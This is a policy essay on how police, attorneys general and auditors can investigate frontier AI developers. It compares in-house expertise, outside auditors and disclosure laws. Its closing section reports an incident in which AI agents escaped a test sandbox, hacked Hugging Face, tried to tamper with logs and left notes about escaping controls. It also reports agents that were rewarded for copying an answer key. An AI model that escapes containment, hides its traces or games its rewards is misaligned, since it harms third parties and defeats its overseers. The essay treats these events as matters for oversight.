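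PoliceAI's budget is £25 million a year, or about £580,000 for each force. That seems affordable, although the money also has to cover pilots and help with forces' set-up costs. As a public employer, PoliceAI may also struggle to recruit and keep the staff it needs. The AI Security Institute has more than twice PoliceAI's annual budget and no police cases to support. With roughly one employee per force, PoliceAI would have to turn some requests away if many forces asked for help with difficult investigations at the same time.

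A national unit also depends on forces to send it their cases. An NCA section that looks for links between serious sexual offences avoids this problem through a rule that requires forces to share relevant case information within 20 working days. An AI unit might need a similar rule, because a small force that does not recognise an AI-enabled crime will not know to ask for help.

The United States has no national police service that could house such a unit for every local force. Attorneys general could pool their resources instead. The fifteen who wrote to OpenAI together in August 2026 might share an engineer, though they would have to agree on who would pay her and whose cases she would work on first.

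### The danger to civil liberties

On 14 July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee on fraud and theft charges from North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. Facial recognition software had picked her out after searching billions of photographs from the internet, and the police did not know exactly how it had reached its result. She could prove that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and had never visited North Dakota. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, uses the case to show what can happen when police let a program's answer replace an investigation.

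An obvious argument against giving police more AI is that they could misuse it. In Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, says AI will give police, prosecutors and the government "a lot more power over us". Ferguson is particularly worried about "agentic policing", in which officers put all their data into an AI system, ask it for the most likely suspect and then work backwards to check the answer. Officers also misuse simpler tools. In April a former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty to using police databases and licence-plate cameras to monitor his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals.

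These are good reasons to restrict what police do with AI, but weaker reasons against teaching police to judge it. A specialist could have explained to the officers in the Lipps case why a match from such a large collection is weak evidence. If the software wrongly matches one photograph in 100 million, a search of three billion will produce about thirty false matches. But knowing this might not have been enough. Lipps went to jail even though the manufacturer said that trained professionals had to corroborate the software's results independently.

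A better safeguard is to separate the unit that investigates developers from the officers who carry out surveillance. The unit needs a company's logs, test results and internal messages, but not live camera feeds or a database of faces. SB 69 fits this model fairly well. It would require the attorney general's programme to study the effects of AI on civil rights, work with civil rights organisations and report publicly every year.

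Britain has moved in the other direction. The Threat Hub belongs to the same centre that helps forces adopt AI, and the wider funding package pays for 40 more live facial recognition units. PoliceAI does plan to test tools for bias and publish a register of those that forces use. Each force's chief officer still decides whether to use a tool and whether its use is ethical. Caputo argues that outsiders need to be able to identify who is responsible for a government decision, and this arrangement could make that harder. After a wrongful arrest, the centre might blame the force for misusing a tool, and the force might say that the centre had approved it.

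Separate staff would still leave a privacy risk. When an attorney general subpoenas a developer's logs, the government may receive the private conversations of thousands of customers who have done nothing wrong. The unit could ask the company to remove names first, or it could take only a sample. It would also need a rule against using the files for any other purpose, because otherwise a detective from another unit could ask for a copy.

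## The case for relying on outside experts and auditors

Hiring specialists closes the gap only if an agency can find them, pay them and keep their knowledge current. Some researchers doubt that governments will manage this for frontier AI and would rather have public authorities draw on people who work elsewhere, such as in testing organisations and universities. An agency could get good help sooner this way, but these experts may depend on the company they are examining for pay or for access to the evidence.

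### Why governments may not catch up

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed argument for this view in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They point out that developers keep many details of their safety and security work confidential, often for good reasons, so someone reading a company's safety report cannot tell whether it leaves out a bad result. They argue that an independent expert therefore has to see the confidential material and report on it.

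Proponents of outside auditing argue that governments are badly placed to do most of the work themselves, partly because government pay is low, AI systems change fast, and examining a frontier system requires long access to a company's internal data. An agency without its own expertise can become a "rubber stamp" for the companies it oversees. Private auditors could pay more. They could also compare developers with one another, which would help an attorney general who has sued one company and needs to know whether its safeguards were worse than those of other developers.

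Supporters of outside auditing also argue that governments already regulate and prosecute, and that if they did all the auditing too, a single institution would hold a great deal of power over AI.

But experts are scarce outside government too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute is larger than either, so the government is one of Britain's largest employers of the kind of expert it is advised to seek outside. Some of the 48 contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations, which would gain business if governments relied on outside auditors.

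### What an auditor would examine

Under this proposal, a third-party auditor would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. The audit would cover criminal misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The auditor would look at the whole company, including its AI systems, computing hardware and decision-making, because a finding can be correct about one model but misleading about the developer. A company might have a well-guarded public chatbot and an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, or it might relax a filter a week after the audit. Computing power that the company cannot account for may point to a model it has not disclosed.

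How much the auditor learns depends on her access to the model. With black-box access, she can only send the model requests and read its answers. Gray-box access shows her part of the model's working, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access lets her examine the model's design and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. She would also need other material, such as logs, incident reports, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, she could work on the company's premises or on a device the company monitors.

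Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, with very rough costs:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Mainly black-box, with a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Gray-box, with samples of logs and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
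| 3: high | Several years | White-box, with authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | As level 3, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Developers can afford a basic level 2 audit, which would cost about as much as Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year. The bigger problem for a prosecutor is that audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026, and it suggested that they could become feasible in 2027 at the earliest, with heavy investment. The audits available now are therefore better suited to routine oversight than to investigating a company that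 may be lying.

Even an honest audit can be wrong. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still notoriously difficult to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

An audit can also help a developer defend itself in court. Brundage and colleagues list possible "evidentiary support in court" among the benefits for developers, because a company can use an audit to show that it took reasonable care. If a company's defence relied mainly on a favourable level 1 report, the attorney general's office would need someone who could explain to a judge what a three-week test could not have found.

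### What public authorities would keep

Brundage and colleagues want governments to set minimum standards for private auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits. Financial auditing in the United States already works much like this. Private firms check companies' accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit publicly traded companies. A similar body for AI could pay more than government salaries, withdraw an auditor's accreditation, impose fines and refer serious violations for enforcement.

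In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose giving private organisations a larger role. A government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI system may approve. It would then license several private regulators and require each bank to buy the services of one of them. The regulator could write rules and penalise violations, or build software that samples the bank's transactions automatically. The government would audit the regulators against the required result.

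Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems. Legislatures are slow to turn broad goals into technical requirements, and industry bodies that could do it faster do not answer to voters. Under their proposal, government would set the goals and private regulators would develop the methods for meeting them. They accept that this will not work everywhere. Clark works for Anthropic, which would probably have to buy these regulators' services.

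The obvious risk is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. An early version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), specified that private regulators should not compete on how well they achieve public goals. They could still compete on things like price and convenience, but this works only if the government can tell when a regulator is falling short. Measuring how close a developer came to a disaster is much harder than counting fraudulent transactions at a bank, and a government that tried would need some of the expertise it hoped to do without.

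In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts, to work out which tests a government should run itself. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive.

One comparison of who carries out audits concludes that public bodies, or experts they appoint, should run gray- and white-box tests for critical risks such as threats to national security. One reason is that some tests produce dangerous information, such as how to make a model assist a cyberattack. Private auditors under public oversight could check a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard black-box tests. The comparison does not measure how well the auditors perform, so it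 is only modest evidence that this division would work.

Governments have built technical expertise in other fields. By one estimate, US public bodies have about 1,800 people auditing civil aircraft and about 1,200 auditing medical devices. A jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds for advanced AI, according to the same source. That would be hard to achieve, but the aircraft and medical device figures are evidence that it is possible.

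Some US states have started to build a market for private audits. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). It also covers auditors' access and the publication of results, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. (The same law imposes disclosure duties on developers, which are a separate remedy.)

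In September, California passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register and bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting AI audits. The SB 813 framework is voluntary and starts on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. McNerney also wrote SB 69, the bill to build AI expertise inside California's Department of Justice, so he evidently supports both approaches. BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that the state should find out where independent verification is necessary before regulating the organisations that might perform it.

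### Outside help that agencies already use

Prosecutors and attorneys general have long hired expert witnesses, and a computer scientist can explain an AI agent's logs to a jury much as an engineer explains why a bridge collapsed. In England, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side that pays. But experts can work only with the evidence the agency has obtained, and those who know frontier systems best may have signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer.

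Universities can also help. Researchers at Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute have already advised British law enforcement on AI-enabled crime, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training professors and graduate students to work on audits. A university laboratory has no product to defend, though it may receive research money or free computing power from a developer. It may also struggle to meet court deadlines.

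Attorneys general also hire private law firms to run large cases, often for a share of the money the state recovers. Several states did this when they sued tobacco companies in the 1990s. The arrangement gives a small office experienced lawyers and the money to pay technical experts, at little upfront cost. But an order that makes a developer improve its safeguards brings in no money, so a firm paid this way may prefer a cash settlement. The attorney general needs to keep control of the choice between them.

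The company itself is the cheapest source of expertise. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other senior executives met California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office was reviewing the company's plan to restructure. A family had recently sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their teenage son plan his suicide. Bonta said afterwards that OpenAI had put "some of their top people in a room with us" to explain what they were doing, Insurance Journal reported. He found Altman "authentically committed" to dealing with the problems his office had raised, and thought the company was moving quickly. He also noted that the restructuring review gave OpenAI a reason beyond user safety to make changes.

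A meeting like this can save months because the people who built the safeguards can explain how they work and answer questions on the spot. But the company chooses what to present, and Bonta's impression of Altman's sincerity could not show whether the safeguards worked. His office sued OpenAI fourteen months later, but over the security of its models rather than children's use of ChatGPT, so the suit does not show that the briefing misled him.

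An agency can get more from a briefing if it keeps a careful record. If a company describes a safeguard in September and its logs later show that the safeguard was switched off, the agency can use the recorded description as evidence.

### Who pays the auditor

Charitable donations and payments from developers now fund most organisations that assess AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may come to favour them without realising it.

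The best-known example of a conflict of interest in financial auditing is the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was checking work it had helped to design, and an unfavourable audit could have cost it both fees. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which reduced some of these conflicts and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board's inspectors have still repeatedly criticised auditors for box-ticking that could miss deeper problems.

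Defenders of auditing reply that an auditor risks its reputation whenever it signs a report. The Transparency Coalition points out that Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. This reply is weak because the same risk did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

Changing who pays auditors is a better answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay them, since an insurer loses money if an audit is too generous. A regulator could pay them from a common fund, or an independent body could collect a levy from the industry. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one model over the others, because there is little evidence on how well each works. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, separate auditing from consulting, and require a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors.

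Some of these rules will be hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. To stay below 15%, a firm would need at least seven clients of equal size, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors may need a higher limit.

### Who grants access, and who can take it away

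Auditors paid from a neutral fund would still need a developer's permission to see anything. Most assessments today depend on private contracts that developers negotiate one at a time. An assessor who publishes harsh findings may worry that the developer will deny her access to its next model. If the developer ends the arrangement, the assessor can report what she has already found, if the contract allows it, and say that the company refused further access.

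Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as a sign that something is wrong, as financial auditors can. Such a refusal might be enough to alarm an insurer or a customer. A prosecutor could use it as a lead but would still have to prove the case.

An attorney general can subpoena both the missing records and the auditor, and a confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse the auditor from complying. Auditors' files could therefore become a valuable source of evidence, but developers that expected this would probably tell voluntary auditors less.

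Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that how the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

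OpenAI disputes their account. It said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a "breach of trust". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say what information was involved. Developers have good reasons for such policies, since a leak could help a competitor or an attacker, and a company that cannot rely on its staff to protect secrets is less likely to let auditors in.

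The public evidence does not show which account is right, but in either case employees who deal with an auditor need to know exactly what they may share. Brundage and colleagues recommend written agreements that set out what auditors may examine and how they may use it, with an independent mediator for disputes and protected channels for whistleblowers. Such an agreement could protect a researcher who followed the rules and give the company a fair basis for acting against one who broke them.

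Laws that require audits would make access less dependent on a developer's goodwill, and the Illinois law is an early attempt. Until more places have such laws, an expert whom an attorney general hires for a case has an advantage over most auditors, because the state pays her and can ask a court to order the company to show her what it has refused to share.

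## The case for relying on legal powers and disclosure duties

Prosecutors have won cases against banks and drug makers that knew far more about finance or medicine than the prosecutors did. US law requires banks to keep records of customers' transactions, report suspicious ones to the government and run a programme to detect money laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, largely because it had neglected these duties. In such a case, the prosecutor compares what the bank did with what the law required, and much of the evidence comes from the bank's own files.

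Some people want to require AI developers to write down how they manage their risks, report serious failures and answer investigators' questions, with a penalty for refusing or lying. The investigating agency would still have to understand the answers, but the developer would do most of the explaining.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that rules aimed at models with particular characteristics, such as the computing power used in training, may quickly go out of date. It compares AI to fields such as financial services and insurance, where risky products change fast and American law often regulates the company itself. A duty placed on an AI developer would also cover the models it builds later.

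### The reasoning behind disclosure duties

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of researchers for advice on governing AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that regulation works badly when an industry knows about a danger, hides its research and profits from the product.

One of their main examples is tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Lawsuits later exposed the deception. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, agreeing to pay an estimated $200–240 billion over the first 25 years. The attorneys general prevailed against an industry that had known much more than they did, but only about four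 decades after the evidence emerged. An early duty to disclose might have shortened that delay.

AI developers also withheld a good deal of information. In a 2024 index of major developers' openness, the average score was 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues argue that more disclosure would help an enforcement agency decide where to use its limited staff. They expect the cost to be fairly low, since companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

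However, they do not think disclosure is enough. They call their approach "trust but verify" and want outside evaluators and whistleblowers to check what companies publish. Their argument therefore supports disclosure as a way to do more with the available expertise, but gives little support to using disclosure in place of expertise.

### What a subpoena can produce

In the United States, a company that receives a subpoena cannot withhold documents on the ground that they might incriminate it, although an individual can refuse to testify for that reason. If a company defies a court order to comply, the judge can hold it in contempt, and destroying the evidence is a crime.

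An attorney general who has filed a suit can also require the company to testify. The office lists the topics it wants to ask about, and the company must choose and prepare a witness to answer on its behalf. If one topic is why a safeguard was off on a certain weekend, the company has to find out. If the witness says that nobody knows, the attorney general can use that answer in the case too.

A developer can ask a judge to narrow a legal demand for information, and it can usually withhold its lawyers' advice. It cannot produce logs it never kept. The harder problem for an office without specialists is knowing what to ask for, and disclosure laws can help. If a developer has published a promise to test every model for hacking ability before its own staff use it, a lawyer with no technical training can ask for the test results.

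### Safety frameworks and incident reports in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they test for catastrophic risk, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the dangers of using models inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

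When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries give the state some information about systems that outsiders may not know exist. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

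Two further rules are probably the most useful to an attorney general. A large developer must follow its own framework, and it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can therefore win a case by showing that the company broke a written promise, without proving that its model was dangerous.

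A cautious company might respond by promising very little. New York's *Senate Bill S10456*, which is still in committee, would set minimum standards for these frameworks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must share the office's costs, register every two years, and name three people who can take the government's questions. The office can add its own reporting requirements, for example on what a company learns after an incident.

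The European Union's AI Act, which has rules for general-purpose models, imposes similar duties on the makers of the most capable ones.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
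| Deadline for a report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
| Who seeks or imposes the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer can then report to the police.

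Ordinary incident reports do not go straight to the attorney general in either state, although the attorney general is the only official who can sue over them. An early draft of SB 53 had the attorney general run the reporting system, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to other state agencies but does not require it to. New York's office must at least consider sending them to the attorney general. The reports are exempt from public records laws in both states, so an attorney general who does not receive one may not know it exists.

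*Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is a study of the California, New York and Illinois laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, sees signs of a consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

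### The EU's power to examine a model

The AI Act goes further than either state law because it lets officials examine the model itself. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can first demand documents and information from the developer. If these do not settle whether the company is complying, or if the Office is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code.

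The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses access or supplies misleading information. Britain's AI Security Institute has none of these powers, and METR's investigators had none when they examined the Hugging Face break-in. The rules apply to all developers that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

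These are administrative powers, so the Commission cannot send anyone to prison. A national prosecutor who wanted the same material for a criminal case would probably need a separate legal basis.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that lawmakers designed the Act for systems that change little after release. AI agents do not fit this assumption well. Different companies may make the model, build the agent and deploy it, and a disclosure duty on the model's maker will not reveal what happened at the company that deployed the agent. The Act also divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the voluntary code of practice on compliance gives developers a lot of discretion, and that overseeing agents takes technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for. The power to appoint experts helps with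 the last problem if someone at the Office can choose the experts and judge their work.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Subpoenas and incident reports both depend on a company to search its own files honestly. An employee may know what it left out.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

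Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that many whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. An employee who reported that her company had ignored its own safety policy might have had no protection, because ignoring the policy was legal. SB 53 largely solves this problem for large developers by making it a violation for them to ignore their own safety policies.

The protection is still narrow. Legislators removed contractors from it late in the process, according to another California State Assembly analysis, and most of a developer's staff are not employed to assess safety risks. The list of people an employee may tell also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, SB 53 would more clearly protect an employee who had taken safety concerns to the attorney general.

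The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought to take AI regulation away from the states, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act just over a week later. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, and under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

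In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would override certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

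Senators were working on a stronger draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

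A law like the House draft would probably suspend most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Attorneys general would probably keep their ordinary consumer protection powers, including the power to issue subpoenas, because those powers apply to all businesses. A suit over how a company develops its models, such as California's against OpenAI, would be harder to classify, and the company would surely argue that the federal law blocked it. Bommasani and colleagues note that weaker federal rules also overrode state efforts against tobacco.

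### The comparison with drug approval

Drug law places a much heavier burden on the company. After a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, a 1938 US law required drug makers to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. A drug without this evidence stays off the market, so a company gains nothing by keeping the regulator uninformed.

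An AI developer in California can release a model as soon as it has published the required report. If the report is poor, the attorney general has to prove it in court. The EU does not require approval for general-purpose models either. The Senate draft's power to block unsafe models would come closer to requiring approval, but it would be weaker than a rule that keeps every model off the market until its developer has proved it safe.

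The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug maker tests a fixed substance, at a stated dose, on patients with a particular illness. A general-purpose model has no such restrictions, so it is hard to say what a proof of safety would contain. Approval before sale would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. A licensing system for AI would have to start earlier, perhaps before a developer lets a model act on its own inside the company.

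Drug approval also needs a great deal of public expertise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employs thousands of people to review drugs and pays for many of them with fees from the industry. But expert review doesn't prevent a drug's maker from later misleading doctors. The FDA approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995, and in 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, the drug's maker, pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. Federal prosecutors in western Virginia built that case, though they could hardly match the company's knowledge of opioids.

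### Whether anyone can read the disclosures

A company can obey a disclosure law and still leave officials confused. Under SB 53, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether the company was using the model internally, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Any lawyer can read such a report but may not be able to tell whether it is true.

An agency's need for technical experts depends on the dispute. Suppose a company's framework commits it to running a security test before staff use a new model, and the logs show that it ran the test three weeks after they started. The agency doesn't need an engineer to see the violation. But if the company ran the test on time and decided that a 2% failure rate was acceptable, the agency needs someone who can judge whether a competent developer would have agreed. Legal powers let an agency bring the first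 kind of case with very few specialists, but they help much less with the second kind, where the most serious negligence would probably occur.

### Who decides what counts as an incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, count only if someone is killed or injured. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model without triggering a report under that heading. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm while amending the bill.

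The Hugging Face break-in is a difficult case under this definition. OpenAI's agents got around their controls and tried to tamper with logs, so the fourth category might apply. A company in OpenAI's position could argue that the agents were taking a test, or that the danger of a catastrophe had not materially increased. The company is the first to decide whether the event qualifies, and if it decides that it doesn't, it might not tell the state.

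A developer's discretion is limited, because failing to report an incident is itself a violation. New York's deadline also starts once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying a formal decision. Members of the public can also report incidents, and a victim such as Hugging Face has its own evidence. But officials in both states must review reports from developers, whereas they can choose whether to review those from the public.

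A simpler rule would leave less to the company's judgement. For example, a law could require a report whenever an AI agent enters another organisation's computers without permission. Officials would then receive more reports about minor events and need more people to read them.

### Whether the fines are large enough

California's legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in the law's top category. The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer in a hurry to release a model could treat fines of this size as a business expense.

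The EU's maximum is much harder to dismiss. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

The state fines are per violation, so several missing documents could cost a developer several million dollars. More importantly, both state laws leave other legal duties in place. A false safety claim might break consumer protection law, under which penalties can grow with the number of misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. An attorney general can also seek a court order. An order that delayed a new model by three months would probably cost a leading developer far more than any fine under SB 53.

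## Does missing expertise hold back investigations of AI developers?

The best test so far of the three views is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company that runs a site where developers share models and data. Within four months, attorneys general from seventeen states had demanded records from OpenAI or told it to preserve them, outside experts had studied the agents' logs, and California had sued. A shortage of specialists did not stop the states from acting. It may have limited what they learned, but it is also easy to blame the shortage for delays that had other causes.

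### The break-in and who noticed it

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software, and had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access. The agents tried to break out on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

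Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew anything was wrong, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face went public on 16 July. California alleges that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer and took five more days to announce that the agents were its own, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

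No public agency discovered any of this. The FBI heard about it from the victim, and the states seem to have learned of it from the news. More engineers in an attorney general's office would have made no difference at this stage, because the office does not monitor companies' internal tests. OpenAI had both the engineers and the logs, and still took about a week to discover what had happened.

The victim, Hugging Face, was an AI company, which helped it read the traces on its own servers and suspect a frontier developer before OpenAI confessed. A hospital or a town council might have found much less. OpenAI has since alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity, according to *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026), and some of them may not have known about it until then.

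A duty to report incidents could help with late detection, but KQED's reading is that California's SB 53 did not apply to the break-in, partly because it began during a safety evaluation. A reporting duty would also have done little in the first week, because the company had not yet noticed the break-in.

### What the states asked for

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues sent OpenAI a list of eleven kinds of material to preserve. They also told it to protect whistleblowers and to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it showed it could do so safely.

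The states wrote openly that they were relying on public reporting. Hugging Face's technical timeline showed them the scale of the attack, which involved more than 17,000 separate actions. People familiar with OpenAI had told Reuters about notes that an agent had left about escaping its controls, and about earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. The states therefore got some of their best leads from insiders who had talked to journalists.

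Three weeks later Alabama turned most of this list into a legal demand. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes sixteen requests under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Steve Marshall, the state's attorney general, announced it on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), where he accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". More than a dozen states joined Alabama's investigation, according to Drecksler's (2026) summary of a POLITICO report.

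In a CNN story carried by KION, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities and the public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted that the company had underestimated how well its models could hack real systems.

### What OpenAI and METR published

Two days after Alabama's announcement, OpenAI released its report, which described warning signs from weeks before the break-in and evidence that the company's own training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their assigned tools failed, and some were rewarded for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but found a way into the original, copied the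 answer and earned full credit.

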